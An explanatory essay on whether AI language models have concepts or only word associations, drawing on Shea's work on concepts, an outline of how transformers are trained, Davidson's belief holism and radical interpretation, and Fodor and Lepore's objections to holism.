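# Do AI systems have concepts or only associations between words? Belief holism and the conditions for content

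## What it would be for an AI system to have a concept

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems can have concepts, which are about things in the world, or only learned associations between words. Most of the dispute concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given the words "the oak lost its", a language model will very probably continue with "leaves". In the texts the model learned from, "leaves" often follows "oak" and "lost its", and a system that had learned only this regularity would produce the right word even though nothing in it was about trees. A person who finishes the sentence the same way is usually thinking of oaks, and may know a good deal about them and also be mistaken about them. What would have to be true of an AI system for it to be thinking of oaks too?

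Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) gives three reasons to care whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, a question closely related to whether they have concepts. First, people explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want, and they will deal with chatbots more and more. Such explanations can be literally true of chatbots if chatbots have beliefs, but are otherwise at best an elaborate metaphor. Second, the answer bears on moral standing, because on one prominent account a being is harmed when its desires go unsatisfied, though moral standing may also require consciousness. Third, the answer bears on safety. Many researchers fear that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's, and much of that discussion assumes that the systems will have goals and some view of how to reach them. If something prevented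 them from having either, they would not necessarily be harmless, but making them safe would involve different work.

### Content, belief and concept

The content of a belief, thought or sentence is how it represents the world, which determines what would make it true or false. For example, the content of "All oaks shed their leaves in autumn" is false because the holm oak is evergreen. To believe something is to take its content to be true, in a way that guides what one infers and does. Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is the property of being directed at something, as a thought about oaks is directed at oaks. Intentionality in this technical sense has no special connection with intending to do things.

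A concept is a component of thoughts. The thought that oaks grow slowly and the thought that the table is made of oak share a component, which philosophers write in capitals as OAK. OAK refers to oaks, and it can appear in any number of other thoughts. Psychologists often use "concept" more broadly, for all the information a person uses to recognise and reason about oaks. There is good reason to distinguish the two, as Shea (2024) does in *Concepts at the Interface*, because a forester and a child know very different things about oaks, yet both seem able to think about them.

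An association is a learned link that makes one item more likely to come up given another, whether or not either item is about anything. For example, "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. People have many associations alongside their concepts, so finding associations in an AI system does not show that it lacks concepts.

Anything with content must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with a frog that has a neural state set off by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state were about whatever caused it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never make a mistake. Most theories therefore add that a state's content depends on what it has the function of responding to, a function that may have come from evolution or learning. A language model that continues "the oak lost its" with "needles" has made a poor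 prediction about text, but it is hard to settle whether it has also made a mistake about oaks.

### Recombining concepts

Shea opens his book by asking the reader to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but anyone with the concepts can have the thought at once. In 1982, the British philosopher Gareth Evans made this ability a requirement for having concepts, which he called the Generality Constraint. If a thinker can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, the thinker must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the oak is old and that the bridge is narrow can also think that the bridge is old. A creature that responded in some special way to old oaks but could not think that a bridge was old would not have the concept OLD.

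The constraint has exceptions. The concepts may have to be of kinds that can combine, such as a name and a predicate, and limits of memory make some thoughts impossible for anyone to have. Shea takes the constraint to hold other things being equal.

The requirement that concepts combine regardless of what they are about still rules out a good deal. Place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, each stand for a location, and when two are active together, they represent their locations as close to each other. An animal can use them to work out a route it has never taken, which is a sort of recombination. But place cells can only represent places as near to other places, so they can't represent one place as older than another.

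This test needs care when applied to a language model, because a model can print any two words side by side. The list "under dogs trees running love" recombines words without expressing a thought. To pass, the system must treat the new combination as having a content of its own, for instance by drawing consequences that follow from the combination but not from its parts.

### Two ways of getting from one thought to the next

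Nicholas Shea's other proposal concerns how a system moves between representations, which are internal states that have content. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021) starts from the idea that a transition can be "faithful to content", meaning that true inputs guarantee true outputs, or at least make them likely. A system can achieve this in two ways.

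The step from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet" is good because of what rain does to streets, and it is not guaranteed to work for other subjects. Shea calls such a transition content-specific. Similarly, a person who has met many dogs may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without recalling the general premise that dogs bark.

The inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is just as good if we replace sparrows with meerkats, flying with being skittish and Abe with Oleg. This kind of transition is content-general. Shea's later book defines a transition as content-general if its faithfulness depends at most on the content of broadly logical terms such as "all", "and" and "if", and as content-specific if it depends on the content of anything else. The difference is one of degree. For example, the step from "every K observed so far has been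 P" to "this K is P" works for a great many properties but not all.

In practice, an observer can tell the two apart by checking whether the way a system treats one input helps predict how it will treat the next. An observer who sees a system go from dogs to barking learns nothing about what it will do with parrots, but one who sees it draw the conclusion about Abe learns a lot about what it should do with Oleg.

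Shea suggests that this is the best way to understand the old contrast between associations and rules. An association, as a style of computation, is a content-specific transition, while a rule works the same way on any input. Millière and Buckner apply the idea to language models, noting that a model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a disposition tied to those particular words. In people, the same concept takes part in both kinds of transition. Seeing fur and whiskers prompts the thought of a cat more or less automatically, and the person can then use the concept CAT in a syllogism. So the mark of a concept is that its owner can also use it in general reasoning, even if the owner associates freely.

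People do not always keep the two apart either, since they accept an invalid syllogism more readily when its conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same weakness in language models in 2024. Because people make this error too, it is poor evidence that a model cannot reason at all. Which kind of transition a given network uses is an empirical question, and part of the answer has to come from studying the network's internal workings.

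Neither test shows whether a system represents anything. A system full of content-specific transitions, like the step from rain to wet streets, may still represent the world, since both ends of that step have content. A short program could join any name to any predicate and apply the sparrow rule to the results, yet its symbols might stand for nothing. To have concepts, a system needs both the right structure and some connection between that structure and the things its concepts are about.

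How much more a system needs depends partly on how we define having a concept. In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, the philosopher Fisher gives the example of the concept LAVENDER. A person can use it to infer that, since lavender is a purple plant, some plants are purple. The concept also gives the person access to how the plant looks and smells and to the movements of picking it, which they can use to imagine how a bush would do by the front door. A language model cannot see, smell or pick anything, so it cannot simulate doing so, and Fisher concludes that it fails this part of the test for having concepts. She leaves open whether it can pass the abstract part, which involves inferences like the one about purple plants.

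Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replies that "concept" is a theoretical term with several legitimate definitions. One requires only general-purpose combination, and it would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. Another could require everything that supports human deliberation, including working memory and control over attention. He does not require access to the senses, though he thinks its absence marks a deep difference between people and current chatbots. He seems right not to require it. A person with no sense of smell can still think about lavender, so no single sense is essential, and a definition should not settle in advance whether a thinker could do without all of them. Requiring recombinable components that are each about something in their own right is stricter than the first definition and much less strict than the second.

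### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first turns each token in the text it is given into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "oak" is the same in a poem as in a furniture catalogue.

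The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention updates them. For every token, attention computes a weighted mixture of information from that token and others in the text (in most chatbots, only earlier ones), giving more weight to those that matter for it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can in this way take up information from "class". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, so that one may track grammatical agreement while another tracks which words refer to the same thing. A further small network processes each vector before the next layer begins. By the last layer the vectors depend heavily on context, and from the final one the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

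P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The cat sat on the", the model might give "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. It selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Each run produces temporary patterns of activity, called activations, while the weights stay fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein look among the activations for states that represent the world, and treat the weights as holding what the model has learned.

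Training sets the weights. Developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text, often trillions of words long. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody enters facts about oaks by hand. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good conversation, and then on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems, which push it towards helpful and accurate answers. Many recent models also go through a stage in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

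A text-only model takes in and produces nothing but text. Many current systems also accept images, and developers build "agents" by connecting a language model to tools and databases, so it can run a search or a program and receive the result as new input. An argument that depends on a model having contact only with text needs further work before it applies to these systems.

### "It only predicts words"

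This account of training suggests a quick argument that a language model has no concepts, since it learns to predict the next word and so does nothing but predict words. The argument has a reasonable basis. As Goldstein and Levinstein observe, pretraining directly pressures a model to find plausible continuations but not to represent the world, and a text-only model has never seen a rainbow or held a hammer.

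The conclusion does not follow, however. Millière and Buckner call the inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores later training, which rewards things other than prediction, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but animals do more than reproduce. The training objective rewards a network for predicting stories about a felled oak well, whether it does so by storing a vast stock of regularities among words or by keeping track of what has happened to the tree.

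Facts about training are still relevant. Millière and Buckner accept that the data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn, and there are mathematical proofs that networks of this design cannot solve certain problems without changes to the design or to the way they are run. Exposing the fallacy also gives no positive reason to think that models have concepts. A more careful sceptic grants that models produce new sentences but says that they succeed only on cases close to their training examples, and can point to tasks on which a trivial change of wording makes performance collapse. Only examining trained models can settle whether their success is limited in this way. Their answers have to be interpreted carefully, since a model may get a question right because the question was in its training data, or get it wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

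### Three views about what gives a belief its content

The evidence an investigator should look for depends on what gives a belief its content. Belief holism is the thesis that what a belief is about depends on its relations to many of the believer's other beliefs. According to holists, a mind with no beliefs about trees, growth or wood could not have a belief about oaks. Atomism is the opposing thesis that a concept can have its content whatever other concepts or beliefs its owner has, so the right connection between the concept OAK and oaks could be enough to give the concept its content.

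Interpretationism addresses a different question, what it is to have beliefs at all. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. An atomist will ask how some state inside a language model is connected with oaks, a holist will ask how the model's many apparent beliefs about trees fit together, and an interpretationist will ask whether attributing those beliefs makes good sense of the model's behaviour. A person can be both a holist and an interpretationist, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson was.

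## Davidson's argument that one belief requires many

Davidson (1917–2003) developed his view of belief in a series of essays. "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) describe how someone could understand a speaker without any prior knowledge of what the speaker means or believes. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he examined the connection between thinking and speaking and argued for belief holism using the example of someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded.

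### Wondering whether a gun is loaded

Davidson claims that even someone who is undecided about whether a gun is loaded must believe many other things to wonder about it, for example that a gun is a weapon and a physical object that lasts for some time.

Davidson argues that one belief requires many because a belief's place in a pattern of other beliefs determines what it is about. Without the pattern, he thinks, the belief has no subject matter. Suppose a woman wonders whether a gun is loaded. She also believes that pulling the trigger of a loaded gun may kill somebody, that she could check by opening the gun and looking for a cartridge, and that if it was loaded last night and nobody has touched it since, it is still loaded. Another person might have none of these beliefs or any like them, and might not think that guns fire, that they can hold anything or even that they are objects. She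 could still look at a gun and say "I wonder whether it's loaded", but it is hard to see what would make her thought about a gun's being loaded rather than a pipe's being blocked, or about anything at all.

Davidson declines to list the beliefs a person needs in order to wonder whether a gun is loaded, and he has good reason. A person can lack almost any single belief about guns and still have that thought. A small child may not know that guns kill, and some philosophers have denied that physical objects last through time, yet both can have it. Davidson claims that anyone with the thought has many related beliefs. It does not follow that they all have some particular belief in common, just as every club has members but no one belongs to every club.

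Many of the beliefs must also be true. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes Davidson as saying that there must be "endless true beliefs" about a thing before any belief can be about it. A false belief has to be false about something, and the more of a person's apparent beliefs about guns we suppose to be false, the less reason we have to say that they are about guns. Davidson's example is the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. They did not believe that the earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and he asks, without answering, whether they were thinking about our earth. Most people would say that they plainly were, since they lived on it and ploughed it. A holist can agree, but only by pointing to the ancients' more basic true beliefs about soil, hills and how far one can walk in a day.

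Anyone who believes that guns are metal weapons will agree, if asked, that a gun is not a cloud, that it is heavier than a feather and that it cannot sing. If all of these count as beliefs, anyone with a few beliefs easily has "endless" others. Davidson's claim is only interesting if the thinker needs a fair number of beliefs that do not follow trivially from one another, and he does not say how many.

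### Understanding a speaker from scratch

Davidson's other argument for holism starts from how anyone could find out what another person believes. His teacher W. V. O. Quine had imagined a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates it as "Lo, a rabbit". Quine's linguist produces a manual that matches the speakers' sentences to her own, whereas Davidson's interpreter, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, produces a theory of the circumstances in which each of their sentences is true. She states those circumstances in her own language, but her theory connects the speakers' words with rabbits and rain rather than with English. In this procedure, which Davidson calls radical interpretation, the interpreter works out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, with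 no prior knowledge of either.

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. To hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true, and Davidson thought an interpreter could detect this from behaviour before knowing what the sentence meant. For example, we can often tell that a stranger agrees with a remark in a language we do not speak. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that holding true is already a semantic attitude. Davidson's interpreter therefore starts with one very general attitude towards sentences, rather than with bare sounds and movements, and uses it to work out all the specific ones.

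In the 1973 essay, he goes from evidence to theory in three steps:

1. Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near Kurt at noon on Saturday.
2. Any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
3. "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker *x* says it at time *t* if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

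The first statement is an observation. Many observations like it support the second, which is only a rough generalisation because people sometimes fail to notice showers or mistake the noise of a sprinkler for rain. The third states the sentence's truth condition, and the interpreter wants a statement like it for every sentence of the language. The interpreter therefore needs some reason to move from the second statement, which is about when speakers take the sentence to be true, to the third, which is about when it is true.

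She also cannot collect truth conditions one at a time, because a language has infinitely many sentences. Her theory must instead be a finite set of rules for words and ways of combining them. Davidson modeled such a theory on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. Williams's *Davidson on reference* gives a small example, in which "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs, and "Not: Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa doesn't run. With a rule for "and" as well, the theory gives a truth condition to each of the infinitely many sentences a speaker can form.

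Having rules for words also helps answer the objection that a truth condition can be correct without giving a sentence's meaning. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is correct that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the sentence doesn't mean that grass is green. A theory that implied this truth condition would have to derive it from rules for "Schnee" and "weiss", and those rules would give wrong results elsewhere, for instance when a German speaker points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the truth conditions are meant to be laws, which hold in imagined circumstances as well as actual ones. If snow were blue, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

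### Charity

Kurt holds "Es regnet" true because of what it means and because of what he believes about the weather. If it meant that the sun was shining, he would hold it true on exactly the same occasions, provided that he mistakenly believed on those occasions, and only those, that the sun was shining. The interpreter therefore can't work out what he means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution is for the interpreter to hold Kurt's beliefs fixed first. She provisionally assumes that he believes what he should believe in his position, works out from this what his sentences mean, and then revises her view of his beliefs wherever the assumption makes what he says and does unintelligible.

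Davidson called the assumption the principle of charity and later divided it into two parts. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely consistent and rational in thought and action. Correspondence requires her to take the speaker to be responding to the features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, describe correspondence as refining Davidson's earlier rule that a speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are largely correct, since it allows for the speaker's history and location. If a speaker sees a wooden decoy through mist and uses the word that the interpreter has been translating as "duck", she should conclude that he has made a mistake she would have made herself, and should not change her translation to "duck or decoy".

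So charity allows for error, and without error the interpreter would have little use for the notion of belief. If a speaker were right about everything, the interpreter could explain which sentences he held true just from their meanings and the facts. She needs the notion of belief to explain cases where what he holds true differs from what is true.

Charity, according to Davidson, is a requirement of interpretation, and despite its name it is not a form of kindness. If an interpreter could find no consistency in what a speaker held true, she would have no grounds for saying that the speaker's noises meant one thing rather than another. In assuming that there is something to interpret, she already assumes that it is largely coherent.

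### A worked example

Suppose an interpreter lives beside a pond and has recorded five sentences from one speaker. She has already worked out that "lom" means dog, "tavi" means fly and "na" means not, and she is trying to decide between two interpretations of "dar".

| Sentence | When the speaker holds it true | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fen dar | Whenever a duck is on the pond | There is a duck | There is something swimming |
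| Fen lom | Whenever a dog is in view | There is a dog | There is a dog |
| Dar tavi | Always | Ducks fly | Swimming things fly |
| Lom na tavi | Always | Dogs do not fly | Dogs do not fly |
| Lom zuri | One afternoon, as a dog paddles across the pond | The dog is swimming | The dog is swimming |

Until that afternoon, every duck the speaker saw was swimming, and she saw nothing else swim. The occasions on which she held "Fen dar" true therefore support both interpretations equally. Someone who had never seen anything but ducks swim could reasonably conclude that swimming things fly, odd as that belief may look.

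Then the dog goes into the water while the speaker watches. There are no ducks about, and she accepts "Lom zuri" and rejects "Fen dar". On the first interpretation, she believes, correctly, that a dog is swimming and that there is no duck. On the second, she watches a dog swim and believes that nothing is swimming. This goes against correspondence, because the interpreter would have believed the opposite in her place. It also goes against coherence, because she believes at the same time that the dog is swimming. Her general beliefs now conflict with what she sees as well, because she believes that swimming things fly, that dogs don't fly, and that this dog is swimming.

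A defender of the second interpretation could still propose that "zuri" means "wet" instead of "swimming", which removes the contradictions. The speaker would then have to believe that the dog was not swimming, perhaps because she thought it was walking on the bottom. If the dog came out dripping and she stopped accepting "Lom zuri", she would need another false belief, such as that dogs dry instantly. Enough changes of this kind can make any interpretation fit what she holds true, but each change makes her beliefs stranger. The first interpretation needs no such changes, so charity favours it.

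In this example, a sentence about a dog helped the interpreter settle the meaning of a word for ducks. It helped because "dar" and "lom" both occur in sentences with "tavi", and because she had to give the speaker a single set of beliefs that made sense of all five sentences. She could not test her translation of "dar" on its own. In a real case, her translations of "lom", "tavi" and "na" would also be open to revision.

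Charity sometimes leaves more than one interpretation. Suppose everything has exactly one shadow. We could take "dar" to refer to the shadows of ducks, and "tavi" to be true of the shadows of things that fly. "Dar tavi" would then be true in the same circumstances as before, and so would every other sentence if we reinterpreted the other words to match. No evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true could distinguish this interpretation from the ordinary one. Quine concluded from cases like this that there is no fact of the matter about what people mean. Davidson thought the rival theories describe the same structure in different ways, as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales describe the same temperatures.

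Lepore and Ludwig explain that Davidson treats reference as a theoretical notion, constrained only by its role in helping an interpreter derive truth conditions. On his view, the content of a whole sentence or belief comes first, and what the concept OAK refers to depends on which assignment of references makes the interpreter's theory work. An atomist would start with what OAK refers to and use that to explain the content of whole sentences and beliefs.

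### Degrees of belief and preference

So far the speaker has either held a sentence true or not, but people are more or less sure of things, and they want some things more than others. Davidson knew this from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes was the subject of much of his early work. He saw that interpreting choices involves the same problem as interpreting speech. Someone may take an umbrella because she thinks rain is likely, or because she thinks it is unlikely but hates getting wet. Her choice depends on both her beliefs and her desires, just as which sentences she holds true depends on both her beliefs and what she means by the sentences.

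The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose that someone prefers cake to fruit and does not care in itself how a coin lands. If she is equally happy with "cake on heads, fruit on tails" and with "fruit on heads, cake on tails", she must think that heads is as likely as tails. Her preferences among bets on the coin then reveal how much she wants various things. Say that on the resulting scale cake is worth 10, fruit 6 and nothing 0. If she is now indifferent between having fruit for certain and having cake only if it rains, then

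10 × P(rain) = 6,

so her degree of belief that it will rain is 0.6. Davidson took from Ramsey the idea of holding one factor fixed to find another, which he then applied to belief and meaning.

Ramsey's method requires an experimenter to offer the subject bets, and so to speak a language that the subject understands. A radical interpreter cannot do this. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson proposed different evidence, namely which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. He used a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a sentence, written *des*, is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the sentence is true. A sentence that is bound to be true is no news at all, so we can set its desirability at 0. The desirabilities of any sentence *s* and its negation, weighted by their probabilities,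 must then balance:

P(s) × des(s) + P(not-s) × des(not-s) = 0

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

P(s) = des(not-s) / (des(not-s) − des(s)).

For example, if "It will rain" has a desirability of 2 for a farmer and "It will not rain" has a desirability of −3, the farmer's degree of belief in rain is −3/−5, or 0.6. To use the formula, the interpreter must know which expression means "not". Davidson argued that the speaker's preferences among compound sentences would let the interpreter identify an expression meaning "not both … and …", which is enough to define "not", "and", "or" and "if".

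Once the interpreter knows a speaker's degrees of belief, she knows more about the links between sentences, such as how much more confident the speaker becomes in "The gun is loaded" on learning that cartridges are missing from the box, or how much less confident on learning that the gun is a replica. This is especially helpful with words such as "electron", whose use does not follow any visible feature of the surroundings. People's preferences often violate the axioms of decision theory, so the interpreter can expect a speaker to satisfy the axioms only approximately. She is again applying the principle of coherence, which now covers the speaker's desires and degrees of confidence.

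### From attributing beliefs to having them

Radical interpretation supports the rule that we should attribute beliefs only as parts of a large, mostly coherent and mostly true set. The gun argument is meant to show something about beliefs themselves, that they would have no content outside such a set. One could accept the rule without accepting this conclusion. Doctors long had to recognise measles by its symptoms, but measles is an infection, and the symptoms are only its effects. By contrast, someone who finds an unfamiliar board game can identify the king only from how all the pieces move and how games end, and being the king is nothing more than having that role in the game. Davidson's conclusion requires belief to be more like being the king than like having measles.

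Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, argues that nothing in the procedure shows this. He imagines a theorist who holds the old-fashioned view that beliefs appear on an inner stage only their owner can see. Ellis thinks this theory is confused, but its defender could agree with everything Davidson says about interpretation. Because the interpreter cannot see the inner stage, she has to work out meaning and belief together, assume broad agreement and look for a coherent pattern. The theorist would say that these are facts about her situation and leave open what beliefs are.

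Ellis identifies a premise, (N), that would fill part of the gap. According to (N), for any being with thoughts, some possible interpreter could find out its beliefs if she had access to all its potential behaviour, meaning everything it would do in any circumstances. If (N) is true, and if interpreters can succeed only with thinkers whose beliefs form a large and mostly coherent pattern, then every thinker's beliefs form such a pattern, and no one could have just one belief.

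This would still give Davidson less than he wants. Every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. Similarly, it could be that all believers have many connected beliefs, but that the connections do not give any of the beliefs its content. Ellis draws a similar distinction between two kinds of interpretationism. On the weaker kind, someone has a belief if and only if they can be interpreted as having it. On the stronger kind, which he calls constitutive interpretationism, having the belief consists in being interpretable that way. Even (N) does not establish the stronger kind.

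There are also reasons to doubt (N) itself. The philosopher John Searle holds that conscious mental states could exist without any connection to behaviour. Colin McGinn says that a person could refuse to let experience shape any of his beliefs, and that no one could interpret him. Ellis adds the case of a person whose overriding aim is to prevent others from finding out what he thinks, and who would die rather than reveal it. His thoughts do cause his behaviour, but many different combinations of beliefs and desires could cause the same behaviour, and Ellis sees little reason to assume that some interpreter could always identify the right one.

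These cases are stronger objections to (N) than to holism. To mislead other people, the deceiver must know a great deal about them and how they form opinions. McGinn's subject may have a large, coherent set of beliefs that no longer match his surroundings, so he is a problem for correspondence. To refute the claim that one belief requires many, a critic would need an example of a thinker with only one belief, or very few, and neither case provides one.

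Ellis finds an argument for (N) in Davidson's 1983 essay "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge". The argument is that speakers who want others to understand them cannot always deceive people about which sentences they hold true, so the public can find out what their words mean and, because belief is connected with meaning, what they believe. Ellis objects, first, that the only connection Davidson had established between belief and meaning was that an interpreter needs to know about one to find out about the other. Second, the argument covers only speakers, so extending it to all thinkers requires the further thesis that only speakers can think. Davidson accepted this thesis and doubted, for example, that a dog barking up an oak has any beliefs about the oak. But Ellis argues that Davidson's reasons, which concern triangulation and the concept of error, themselves assume that interpretation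 reveals what thought is, which would make the argument circular.

Lepore and Ludwig are less critical, but they also find an assumption here: that the interpreter's position is the basic one from which to understand what belief is. They call this Davidson's "fundamental assumption". If it is true, then whatever the interpreter has to assume about believers is part of what it is to be a believer, and does not merely reflect the limits of her knowledge. Davidson put the view bluntly in a later essay, which Ellis quotes: "what we could not interpret is not thought."

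Davidson could defend the assumption by saying that people use the concept BELIEF to make sense of one another, so it could not apply to something no one could ever make sense of. This is plausible but may not be enough to support the assumption. People used the concept MEASLES to classify patients by their rashes long before anyone knew about viruses. The disease turned out to have a nature that the rashes did not reveal, and belief could also turn out to have a hidden nature.

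Ellis's criticism therefore succeeds against the attempt to derive holism from radical interpretation, but it does not affect the gun argument, which does not involve an interpreter. In that argument, Davidson takes away the surrounding beliefs and asks what still makes the thought about guns. Atomists can answer that the thinker's concept GUN is connected in the right way with guns. Davidson cannot dismiss such connections, because he himself thinks that our most basic beliefs are about the things that usually cause them. He has to show that the connections could not give the thought its content without other beliefs, and radical interpretation does not show that.

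### Dennett's and Lewis's versions

Other interpretationists disagree with Davidson about who the interpreter is and what she has to go on.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett bases his account of belief on prediction. One can often predict what a chess computer will do by supposing that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In "True Believers" (1981), he says that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. The strategy doesn't require translating anything, so on his account animals and machines can have beliefs without having a language.

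Dennett's view is still holistic, but holism becomes a matter of degree. He considers a thermostat, which one could describe as believing that the room is too cold. The same device could regulate something else, so little about it makes the supposed belief about a room, or about cold. If we give it more ways to detect the temperature and more ways to heat the house, it would suit fewer other surroundings, and its states become more definitely about the house. Dennett thinks real belief begins at no particular point on this scale, whereas Davidson thinks that thermostats, and dogs too, have no beliefs.

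Critics asked whether beliefs on this view are real or just useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared them to a pattern of stripes in a picture partly obscured by random dots. The pattern is real if someone can describe the picture more briefly by mentioning the stripes and listing the exceptions than by listing every dot. Two observers might find different patterns in the same picture, each with its own exceptions, and Dennett does not think one of them has to be wrong. Brons, in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, extends the comparison by arguing that a report such as "She thinks the gun is loaded" describes what someone believes without specifying it exactly, so different sentences can correctly describe the same belief.

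The American philosopher David Lewis published his own "Radical Interpretation" in 1974. He imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside him, and asks us to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis's constraints include a principle of charity, which says that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life. Another principle says that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. These principles largely fix Karl's beliefs and desires before his language is considered, while Davidson works out belief and meaning together.

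Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, and he says explicitly that he is not asking how anyone could find out about Karl. He uses the interpreter only to present the constraints vividly. He therefore never has to argue from attributing beliefs to having them, so Ellis's circle does not arise for him. He does have to show that these constraints are what makes something a belief. He thinks they are, because they spell out what people ordinarily take a person to be.

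A more recent dissertation, *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, ties belief to actual interpreters instead of ideal ones. It defends the view that to have a belief is to act, think and feel in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. People say that a cat believes it is dinner time, and the dissertation counts the cat as a believer. This fits ordinary talk better than Davidson's view does. The drawback is that two communities of attributors might pick out different patterns, and whether the cat had the belief would then depend on which community one asked.

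## How much of the network a concept needs

Davidson's argument that having one belief requires having many leaves open whether all of a person's beliefs help determine the content of each one, or only some do. On the version of holism in which they all do, any difference between two people in the conceptual role of TREE (the pattern of inferences and other transitions the concept takes part in) is also a difference in content. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) that no two people would then share a concept, and no one would keep a concept through a change of mind.

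### Sharing nine beliefs out of ten

Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten beliefs about trees. They agree on nine, for instance that trees are plants, that trees can shade a house and that builders make beams from them. They disagree on the tenth, because Ana correctly believes that the tallest trees are over a hundred metres tall and Ben denies it.

If having the same concept requires having all the same beliefs, then Ana and Ben have different concepts of a tree. Each of the nine beliefs they seemed to share contains that concept, so Ana's belief that trees are plants differs in content from Ben's, and they share no beliefs about trees. Nor do they disagree about the tenth, since Ben has not denied what Ana asserted. If he reads about the redwoods of California and changes his mind, he has swapped one concept for another rather than discovered that he was wrong. His old belief had a different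 content and may have been true.

The problem spreads to other concepts. In *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, the philosopher Jackman gives the example of Peter, who infers that something tends to like cheese if it is a dog, and Roger, who does not. They mean different things by "dog", so they draw different conclusions when they infer that a building is not a dog. They must then also mean different things by "building", and so on through the language. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge that some philosophers have been willing to accept this.

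A less drastic reply is that people only need similar concepts. Ana and Ben agree on nine beliefs out of ten, so we could say that their concepts are 0.9 similar, which seems close enough for a conversation about trees. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defends holists here. Holists have a theory of what would make two contents identical, and if no two contents ever are in practice, they can use similarity to explain how people understand one another.

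The figure of 0.9 is hard to justify, though. To count nine shared beliefs, we had to treat Ana's belief that trees are plants as the same belief as Ben's, which this kind of holist denies. We could instead count the sentences they both accept, but two people could accept the same sentences and use the word "tree" for different things.

Similarity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. If eleven people stand in a row and each agrees with the next on nine of the ten questions about trees, the two at the ends may agree on none. If the threshold for having the same concept were agreement on eight questions, the first person could share a concept with the third, and the third with the fifth, while the first and fifth agreed on only six and so had different concepts.

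Some beliefs presumably also matter more than others. Suppose one of the ten has a weight of 11 and the others have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 20. If Ana and Ben agree on nine of the ten beliefs, their similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, when they differ on a minor belief, but 9/20, or 0.45, when they differ on the major one.

Two people's beliefs can also differ without conflicting, because one person has beliefs the other lacks. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Similarly, a forester might have all ten of Ana's beliefs about trees and ninety more. Do their concepts match completely, because the forester shares all of Ana's beliefs, or only by a tenth, because Ana shares ten of the forester's hundred?

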